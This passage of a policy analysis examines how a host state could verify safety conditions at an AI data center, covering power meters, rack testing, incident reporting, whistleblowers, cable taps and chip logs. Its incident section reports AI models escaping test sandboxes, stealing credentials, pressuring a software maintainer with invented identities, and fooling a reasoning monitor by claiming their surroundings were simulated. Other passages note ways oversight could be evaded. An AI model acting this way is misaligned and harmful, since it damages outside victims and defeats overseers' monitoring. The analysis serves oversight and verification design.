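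The planned Western Downs campus in Queensland could be a real case, because AISI has tested some of Anthropic's models in Britain. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation practices and share research findings. An Australian evaluation condition that relied on British tests would need a separate arrangement, because sharing research findings is different from handing over a developer's confidential test results.

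The host also learns little about any one site from a customer test. The tenant can send requests to any of its data centers, so the host may be testing servers in another country. The permit could require a connection that leads only to the example site, but the host would still depend on the operator to route the requests correctly.

An inspector could avoid this by choosing a rack at random, having a technician disconnect it from outside networks, and asking it the test questions directly. If a fifth of the racks ran an untested model, and the statistical test detected the swap 77% of the time, inspectors would need to check 18 racks to have a 95% chance of finding it. But at a 5% false-alarm rate per rack, checking 18 racks that all ran the approved model would have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so inspectors should retest any flagged rack with more questions. They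 should also begin as soon as they choose a rack, because the operator could load the approved model within minutes.

None of this helps if the site only trains the model. The host could require an evaluation before the finished weights leave the country, but an encrypted copy of the weights looks like other network traffic. Unless the host limits how fast data can leave the site, it would have to ask the developer when the transfer took place.

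## Checking incident reporting

The fifth condition requires the operator to tell the host about serious incidents, such as a theft of weights or a model acting outside its permissions. If the host hears nothing from the example site for a year, there may have been no incidents, or the operator may have hidden some or failed to notice them.

To check incident reporting, the host has to learn that an incident happened before it can ask why nobody reported it. For the other conditions, it already has something to examine, such as a cooling tower, a rack or a model's answers.

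### Incidents that leave a trace outside

| Incident | Trace outside the company | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or power failure | Smoke, emergency calls, a sudden drop in load | Fire service, grid company, insurer |
| Harm to users | Complaints, medical records, lawsuits | Users, hospitals, courts |
| Theft of data or weights | Often none, unless the thief uses or sells them | Intelligence agencies, security researchers |
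| A model attacks an outside system | Login records, malicious files | The victim, which may not know the source |
| A model misbehaves inside the company | None | Nobody outside |

A battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 took hundreds of public services offline, so nobody could have hidden it. At the example site, the host's own fire service would know about such a fire whatever the operator reported. The grid company would also see a power failure as a sudden drop in load, although a crashed training run can cause a similar drop.

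Harm to users is harder to trace. If someone were injured by following a model's medical advice, the hospital would record the injury but probably not the model's role in it, and the user may live in another country.

The hardest incidents to check are those in which a model misbehaves inside the developer that rents the chips. The only records may be in the developer's logs, which the operator may never see. If the condition binds only the operator, the operator can comply fully while the developer conceals the incident.

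### What current laws require

Three laws set out reporting duties for the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
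| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, under a law that builds on California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

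The EU's voluntary code of practice, which many leading developers have signed, sets fixed deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

None of the three laws binds a company that only runs the building. The EU's NIS2 Directive does cover data center providers and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant security incident, but that warning may go to another member state.

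California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, so a host that copied the definition would not hear about most thefts of weights. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly committee described as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

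A host state also cannot expect to see the reports that developers send to California. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, officials may share the reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Even legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025).

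California also requires large developers to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This requirement would be useful to a host because a missing quarterly summary is easy to notice, unlike a missing incident report. The host would still depend on the developer to write the summary honestly.

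No public figures yet show how well these duties work. Cal OES gives no count of the reports it has received, and California does not have to publish yearly anonymized summaries until 2027, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. The European Commission does not appear to have published a count for 2026 either.

### Incidents the developer had not noticed

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a developer can be unaware of its own incidents for months. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results of that search, which covered 141,006 test runs.

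In three incidents, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organization during tests that were supposed to run without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The victims had the evidence in their own systems, but it was no help to regulators because the victims did not know it was there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check its account with them.

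Anthropic's first search also missed one of four incidents, even though the company had full access to its own logs. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of test runs it had overlooked. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases of similar severity.

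Two disclosures in nine days, by OpenAI and Anthropic, expose a weakness in deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found the first three incidents on July 24 and published them on July 30, well within 15 days, although one had happened in April. If it had never searched, it would have had nothing to report and would not have missed a deadline. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that the two disclosures do not establish an industry pattern.

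Better monitoring does not fully solve this. Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the argument as sound.

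A report filed quickly can also be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behavior. After weeks of further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. A host that sets a short deadline should therefore also require a later report.

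### Who knew first in two other cases

In the Cathedral case, outsiders knew about the intrusion from the start because they carried it out. Cathedral's AI agents were looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems under a program that pays researchers who find them. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights.

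Anthropic and Cathedral both knew about the intrusion before the public did. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic also informed US federal officials. The accounts do not mention reports to other governments, and a host state might have learned of the intrusion only from the press in late October.

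Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools, so it had a reason to publicize what it found. A spy would have kept the findings secret, and the host state would then have depended on Anthropic's monitoring and its willingness to report. Even with accounts from both Cathedral and Anthropic, the facts are in dispute. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications and of not disclosing everything it had done.

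In AISI's July 2026 test, the tester and the target each had part of the information. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, the model proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. The behavior took place between July 25 and 28. AISI learned of it on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

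The maintainer may therefore have seen the attack before AISI did, but saw only suspicious code from unknown accounts. AISI knew where the traffic came from but had no system designed to monitor the exercise in real time. If the example site had hosted such a test, the host state could have learned from a complaint by the maintainer that an attack had happened, but probably not that it came from a model on its territory.

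AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and then published its findings. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed. A company that could lose its permit would have less reason to publish than AISI, whose job is to find such behavior.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A host can estimate how many incidents it has not heard about by checking how many incidents on a second list, compiled from outside sources, also appear in the operator's reports. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then seeing how many of the next catch are marked.

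Suppose N incidents took place. The operator reported n₁ of them, outsiders found n₂, and m are on both lists. If the operator is equally likely to report an incident whether or not outsiders find it, the share it reported of the outsiders' incidents should be about the same as the share it reported of all incidents:

m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N

Solving for N gives

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If the operator reports 12 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. The two lists together contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 would be missing from both. The operator would have reported 40% of the total.

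The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 28, with a 95% confidence range from 18, the number already known, to about 41. If officials failed to see that two entries described the same event, they would count three matches instead of four, and the uncorrected estimate would rise from 30 to 40.

A larger problem is that the two lists are rarely independent, because the more visible incidents tend to appear on both. Suppose six of the operator's 12 reports concern events inside the company that outsiders could never have found. The method then works only for the visible incidents, and gives an estimate of 6 × 10 ÷ 4 = 15. The number of invisible incidents remains unknown. If the operator reported one in ten of those, there would be 60, and the true total would be 75 instead of 30.

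An operator can also create the dependence on purpose by waiting to see which incidents outsiders publish and then reporting those. Every incident on the outsiders' list will then also be on the operator's. With 12 reports, ten outside findings and ten matches, the estimated total is 12, so the operator appears to have reported everything. The host should therefore keep its own list confidential until the reporting deadline has passed.

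A public list of incidents can also be copied from the developer's reports. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers incidents that Anthropic had disclosed. If the host used that monitor as its second list, entries like this one would always match the developer's reports. Fire service records, complaints to internet providers and victims' reports to the police would be better, because people create them without waiting for the operator to disclose anything.

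This method has revealed large gaps in an older reporting system. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the official US survey of workplace injuries and illnesses, which relies on employers' records, with other databases in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. The survey missed 61% of the cases, or up to 68% when they included an estimate of cases missing from every database. An injured worker knows about the injury and may claim compensation. Many AI incidents have no such victim, so there is little reason to expect AI companies to report more fully.

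A single site will probably have too few incidents for a useful estimate. The host could combine incidents from all the data centers in the country, which would show whether reporting is poor overall but not which operator is at fault. For incidents that leave no trace outside the site, the host has to rely on the people who were there.

### Whistleblowers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and staff interviews as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They note that whistleblower programs are relatively simple, have precedents and need no new technology, but object that nobody knows how well they would work, because this depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

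The formula for sampling racks also gives the chance that at least one employee will tell the host about a hidden incident. If each employee who knows has a 5% chance of telling, that chance is 14% if three people know, 64% if 20 know, and 95% if 59 know. These figures assume that employees decide independently. In practice, they fear the same employer and may all hold shares in it, so the real chance for a large group is probably lower.

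Who knows about an incident depends on what happened. Technicians and guards at the example site would know about a fire, a stolen server or an unexplained shutdown. The security team, which may work in another country, would know about an intrusion. If a model misbehaved, the only people who knew might be a few researchers at the developer's headquarters and the managers and lawyers who decided not to report it. The host can therefore give the least protection to witnesses of the incidents that are hardest to see from outside.

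The host can protect staff on its own territory by forbidding dismissal and other retaliation, and by voiding any contract clause that stops them from talking to the regulator. The EU's whistleblower directive does both. It also covers contractors and former employees, and requires an employer that punishes a whistleblower to prove it had another reason. Since August 2026, these protections have extended to people who report breaches of the AI Act. A condition in a national permit is not part of the AI Act, so even an EU host may need its own law to protect people who report breaches of that condition.

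The host can do much less for staff abroad, because the home state's courts decide whether a dismissal was lawful. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company, but not those who go to a foreign regulator. US trade secrets law similarly protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to American officials to report a suspected crime, but does not mention foreign officials.

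An employee may also have a lot of money at stake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that researcher Jacob Coxon, who spoke publicly about the pressure to cut corners in the AI race, gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. A host state can't restore lost shares by enforcing its employment law.

The host state could instead pay whistleblowers rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and people living abroad can qualify. The host could also treat retaliation against any employee, in any country, as a breach of the permit. This would give the operator a reason not to retaliate, though it would not get anyone their job back. If the tenant is the employer, its contract would also have to prohibit retaliation.

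Anonymity is the most practical protection for someone abroad, but it may fail if only three people knew about the incident. The host should therefore ask for as little as possible. A message that gives only the date of an incident and the team involved need not contain trade secrets, and the host can then order the operator to produce that day's records. This also protects the operator from false accusations, since the host would act on the records and not on the message alone. Baker and colleagues also envisage programs with a narrow scope, in which staff report in confidence instead of going public.

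### Interviews

The host can interview technicians without waiting for anyone to volunteer. If it questions all the technicians at the site, the employer cannot tell from the list of interviews who revealed something. Baker and colleagues think interviews are useful mainly for exposing inconsistencies, and that their main weakness is that people can lie without being caught. They add that better lie detection might help, but that governments could abuse it.

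Inspectors should ask specific questions whose answers they can check against records and other people's accounts. Staff can easily answer no to "Have there been any incidents?", but it is harder to invent an answer to "When did someone last call you in at night, and why?", because the gate log shows who came in and colleagues have to give the same reason. Inspectors should question people separately and on the same day. Honest staff may misremember dates, so inspectors should treat a contradiction as a reason to ask for records.

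The company's lawyer may want to attend interviews with employees, which would discourage them from contradicting the company's account. The host's law could let employees choose their own adviser. An employee who may have committed an offense will usually have a right to stay silent, so threatening penalties for false answers will not make everyone talk.

Interviews with local technicians reveal little about what a model did, because the technicians do not read its logs. To find out, the host needs to question the developer's researchers, who may be abroad. A developer can allow such interviews, as Anthropic did in an agreement that lets METR question its employees about the four incidents and lets those employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic signed it voluntarily after disclosing the first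 incidents itself, but a host would most need such interviews when the developer had disclosed nothing.

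## Conditions that rest on the operator's word, and terms that would change that

An operator that wants a permit may offer promises beyond the five conditions at the example site. It might promise that nobody will use the site for military work, or that its tenant will delete a dangerous model. Such promises are easy to make, and most are declaratory because a breach would leave no evidence the host could obtain.

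### Five promises and the trace test

A ban on military or surveillance use is hard to check because a model that identifies faces for a police force can run on the same chips as one that sorts holiday photographs. Only the requests and the contract differ, and customers normally encrypt their requests in transit. The host can order the operator to hand over its customer list, then compare the list with invoices and published defense contracts. But a ministry can buy through a contractor, and a service that fills one of the site's 640 racks would use only about 0.16% of the site's power.

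Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule on military models could restrict the data that go into them, such as data on weapons, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report on agreements between states, rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort.

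The host might also forbid the tenant to use the site to automate AI research. AI agents that write code and design experiments for the next model look like agents doing any other programming. The best partial sign is how the tenant's sales compare with the computing it rents. If it rents 46,000 processors but sells services that need only half of them, it is probably using the rest itself or leaving them idle. This would not show the host whether the tenant's own use was research. Automation would also leave fewer people to report a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, but Baker and colleagues expect that AI development could need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

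If the operator promises to delete a model, an inspector can watch an engineer delete the copy at the site but cannot establish that no other copy exists. A one-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive. The host can check whether the service has stopped offering the model, but this is only partial evidence of deletion. If the same model reappeared under another name, statistical tests comparing its answers with the original model's might reveal it, provided the host had kept some of the original answers.

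A promise to pause development at a danger threshold depends on knowing when a model has reached it, and the developer's own test results are usually the only evidence. If training at the site continues, the host cannot tell whether the developer ignored the threshold or has not reached it. If training stops, the developer may be continuing abroad. A much better model released soon after a declared pause would suggest that development had continued, but the host would see this evidence only after the pause had failed.

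An operator or tenant may also promise to follow its own safety framework, its published account of how it will manage dangerous capabilities. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied and can revise the text. The host can check only the parts that produce something public. If the framework requires the company to publish a report by a certain date, the host can see whether the report appeared, but not whether it is accurate.

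### A promise withdrawn in public

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

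On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this commitment. Firstpost reports that the company blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the old policy had a single trigger for stopping, while the new one allows more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

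Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework and says the new version makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by AI companies worthless.

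Anthropic announced the change openly, so there was no hidden breach for a verifier to find. If a 2025 permit had required the tenant of the example site to "follow its safety framework", the tenant could have made the same change and, without breaching the permit, continued training in a situation where the old version required a pause.

Anthropic issued three more versions of its framework by May 26, bringing the total to eight in less than three years. A host that wants to hold a company to its framework should therefore attach a dated copy to the permit and require the host's consent before any change applies at the site. A company may refuse this term, but the host is better off learning that before construction than afterwards.

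### Whether declarations are worth having

A declaration the host cannot check still matters if the truth comes out later. If a leaked email revealed surveillance work that the permit prohibited, the host could withdraw the permit. Without that condition, it might have no legal ground to act. Prosecutors could also prosecute an executive who had knowingly signed a false declaration, without having to show that the work harmed anyone.

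A secret breach is also more likely to leak the longer it lasts. If the chance of a leak is 5% each year, the chance over a 20-year permit is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they can recognize and report false ones. The host can also make refusal to cooperate itself a breach, so it doesn't have to prove what the operator was hiding.

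Reputation gives a company some reason to keep a public promise, but the prospect of bad press did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment.

The case against declarations is that they can make a site look safer than the evidence warrants. A signature is weak evidence of compliance if almost every operator signs. Suppose the host thinks an operator has a 50% chance of complying. If all compliant operators sign, and so do 95% of the others, a signature should raise the host's confidence only to 51%. A minister may still present the permit as full of safety conditions, and the host may have conceded something in return, such as a higher power cap. Honest operators also lose business, because they turn away customers whom a dishonest competitor accepts after signing the same declaration.

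Much of this harm depends on how the host treats the declaration. The host can list declaratory conditions separately in the permit, state publicly that nobody verifies them, and give no concessions in return for them. Under those terms the conditions are worth having, mainly because they give the host grounds to act after a leak.

### What to ask for before construction

Before construction, the operator needs a permit and a grid connection, and the host can usually refuse both without owing compensation. Installing monitoring equipment is also cheaper while the cable ducts are still open. The host could use this position to ask for five terms.

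| Permit term | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's own fast power meter | How much power the site draws, and whether it has the rhythm of large training | Meters exist, but detection of training needs trials at real sites | Low |
| Slow links between racks | That one large training run across the site would be impractical | Possible with existing network equipment | Low |
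| Taps on all cables leaving the site | That declared work accounts for the data going in and out | A design only | Moderate |
| Secured logs in the chips | Which model, code and data each job used | Early versions exist but have security flaws | Moderate |
| A small trusted cluster | That sampled work took place as declared | Researchers have tested parts of the method on small models | High |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that the rules would have to cover military and intelligence work. A host checking a commercial operator may accept less certainty and start sooner.

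### Meters and slow links

The host should own the power meters, including those on any generators, and choose how often they take readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated the readiness of 20 monitoring and control mechanisms, and found that coarse power monitoring was deployable but that recognizing AI work from power data still needed some engineering. A competitor could use the readings to learn when the tenant trains and roughly on what scale, so the host should keep them confidential. The permit should also limit how far the operator may smooth its power use, or give the host a second meter behind the smoothing equipment.

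The host could also reserve the right to attach current probes to individual chips. The monitor Kimpson tested set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second recordings of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training, or 90 seconds in total, the monitor no longer detected a training job hidden beside inference. It still flagged over 99% of openly run training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training job would have thought it was working. The permit should therefore let inspectors control what the chips run during these recordings.

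Slow links address training more directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes arranging chips in small groups, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Large training runs usually use thousands of chips, so limiting pods to about a hundred may be enough to prevent them. At the example site, each rack of 72 processors could be one pod.

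Suppose the tenant wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters, and each rack had to send two bytes per parameter, or 16 trillion bits in total, after every training step. Connections between chips in a data center often exceed 400 gigabits per second, so 72 of them together could send this in about half a second. A single link running at one gigabit per second would take almost four and a half hours.

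The same link would be fast enough for inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports about 200 bytes of overhead for each token streamed to a chatbot customer. At that rate, a rack producing 100,000 tokens a second would need only about 160 megabits per second. Inspectors could trace the cables and measure the speed without seeing the model.

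This limit works only if the chips need to exchange data constantly. Harack and colleagues also assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to split training among distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If each rack trained alone for 500 one-second steps and then compressed its update thirtyfold, sending the update would take about nine minutes. The run would proceed at roughly half speed, provided the model still learned as well.

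### Taps on the cables

A tap copies or intercepts the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that taps every connection between a data center and the outside world without showing the host the data. It would work as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and from which nobody can practically reconstruct them.
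2. The host receives only the hashes. The operator can watch this connection through an optical splitter to confirm that nothing else goes to the host.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The host later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the work and checks it against the rules without showing the data to the host.

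If the operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

An operator could try to smuggle results out in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers. The device would change the timing and overwrite those parts. This would make it hard to send results out by cable, but it would not stop undeclared work inside the building. The host would also have to watch for hidden connections and for people carrying drives out.

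Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage could be a bigger burden. One 100-gigabit link running at full speed would produce about 1.1 petabytes of data a day, and much of it could be customers' private conversations, which would attract thieves.

Taps on the links between chips would reveal more about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues find that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware, and that the host could read the traffic only if the operator left it unencrypted or shared the keys.

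### Logs in the chips

A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, this software would sign a record of the model, code and data used in every job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let the host run tests on a model without seeing its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

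Signed logs would give the host the clearest view of what the chips did, but only if the operator could not tamper with them. Existing security features of this kind have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. A manufacturer usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips it has already sold. Replacing 46,000 chips at the example site would cost about $1.4 billion at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume.

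Logs that count operations would be especially useful for a FLOP limit. H100s already have such counters, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, the host could collect the existing logs as supporting evidence. It could also require secure chips when the operator next replaces its hardware, if they are available by then.

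### Re-running samples of the work

A trusted cluster is a small group of chips that the host supplies and guards, in a room where the operator controls what information leaves. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. The host picks two consecutive copies at random. The cluster starts from the earlier copy, repeats the declared steps with the declared data, and checks whether it arrives at the later copy. Only a result such as "pass" or "fail" needs to leave the room.

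For inference, the match can be exact. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the same model and prompt give bit-for-bit identical results if the chip type, the software and the number of requests processed together are also the same. Most of these details rarely change, so the operator would mainly have to record one extra number each time the model runs. This did not hold for some compressed models, because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so a host may not always need the same chips as the operator.

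Training is harder to check. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional re-runs. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report that it adds little work for the developer. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would be 500 times as large as the largest model they tested. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could fabricate records of training that never took place, and that catching this would require further tests.

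Re-running samples can show that the declared work took place, but not that the site did nothing else. To check for other work, the host would have to compare the energy needed for the declared work with the meter readings. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that re-running could reduce the hidden work a meter cannot rule out from 1.16 to 0.34 times a machine's full capacity. This assumes that the host's chips use about as much energy per operation as the operator's. Measurements on A100s of the same model agreed to within a few percent, but the firmware and cooling at a real site may differ. At the example site, 0.34 of full capacity would be about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, so a month-long run of that size could remain hidden even with re-running.

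A developer will probably resist this term the most, because its weights, data and code would all enter a room full of the host's equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest shielding the room electromagnetically and having the developer's guards search everyone who leaves.

### Rewriting a condition so that the host can check it

Some conditions become easier to check if the host limits a measurable proxy for what it wants to limit. Instead of forbidding training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could allow training only in one separately metered hall with 4 MW of IT power and require slow links for all other racks. Even with the chips used at Colossus 2, the hall would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The host would then rely on a meter and a cable inspection instead of the tenant's account of its training runs. As chips become more efficient, the host would have to lower the power cap by more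 than a third each year to keep the same limit on computing.

The declaratory promises can be rewritten in a similar way.

| Promise | Version the host could check | Evidence | What this version would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military or surveillance use | No sale of the site's capacity to listed organizations | Invoices, tax records, published contracts | Purchases through an intermediary |
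| No automated AI research | The tenant uses at most 20% of the capacity for itself | Customer invoices compared with metered power | Research within the 20% |
| Deletion of a model | The site stops serving the model by a set date | Customer tests and random rack checks | Stored copies and use elsewhere |
| A pause at a danger threshold | The site cuts its power to 10 MW within a day of an order from the host | Power meter | Dangers the host does not know about, and work at other sites |
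| Following a safety framework | The company publishes specified reports on fixed dates | The reports themselves | False or incomplete reports |

The rewritten version can be both too strict and too lenient. The 4 MW cap would prevent some harmless training but allow a small model with a dangerous specialty. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that FLOP limits may not capture the harm a government wants to prevent. The host should therefore also keep the original promise in the permit. The rewritten version gives the host routine evidence, and the promise gives it grounds to act if it learns of a breach some other way.

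### Cutting off the power

A host that can order the grid company to disconnect a site can enforce any condition there, but this ability does not help it detect a breach. Nuclear inspection separates detection from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations and refers them to governments, which decide how to respond.

An order to cut the site's power has to cover backup generators and gas turbines as well as the grid connection, or the site could keep running. It would also interrupt service for all the site's customers, which could include local hospitals and banks, so the operator may doubt that the host state would issue it. Cutting the power would not erase the model weights on the site's disks or in any copies abroad.

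Milder steps are more credible when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions and focused investigations, then moving to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties. A partial power cut is another option. The meter would show whether the operator had obeyed, but the cut would only slow a large training run.

### Would operators build elsewhere?

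An operator that dislikes these terms can look for a less demanding host. How likely it is to leave depends on the term. Setting aside one rack's worth of capacity for a trusted cluster would cost the example site about $1.9 million a year in lost rent, while a month's delay in opening would cost about $100 million. A host that offers a quick permit and grid connection could therefore ask for inexpensive monitoring in return.

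The objection is stronger for terms that restrict the business or expose its secrets. A company that wants to train large models has little use for a site with slow links, and a developer that fears theft may refuse a trusted cluster whatever the incentive. Thailand's new rules do not cover AI safety, so they offer little guidance on how operators would react.

Building data centers in the United States is also difficult. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that many American communities have turned against data centers, and that technology companies now promise more money and less secrecy to places that accept them.

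The US government could still change the calculation for American operators. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He did not say how the tax would work, which companies would pay or when it would start, and said he had not yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Trump first said he would not allow such projects, then that companies could build them but would have to pay. His stated reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centers.

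Trump's only example was a planned data center in Finland. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, notes that he did not name the company, but that Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites. A White House summary repeated his remarks, but none of that day's releases set out a policy. No order or bill to introduce the tax appears to have followed by early December.

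If the United States introduced such a tax, new projects abroad would become less profitable, and hosts would find it harder to insist on costly terms. An operator might also try to renegotiate a permit it had already signed. The host could state in the permit that a change in the operator's taxes at home is not a reason to reopen the safety conditions.
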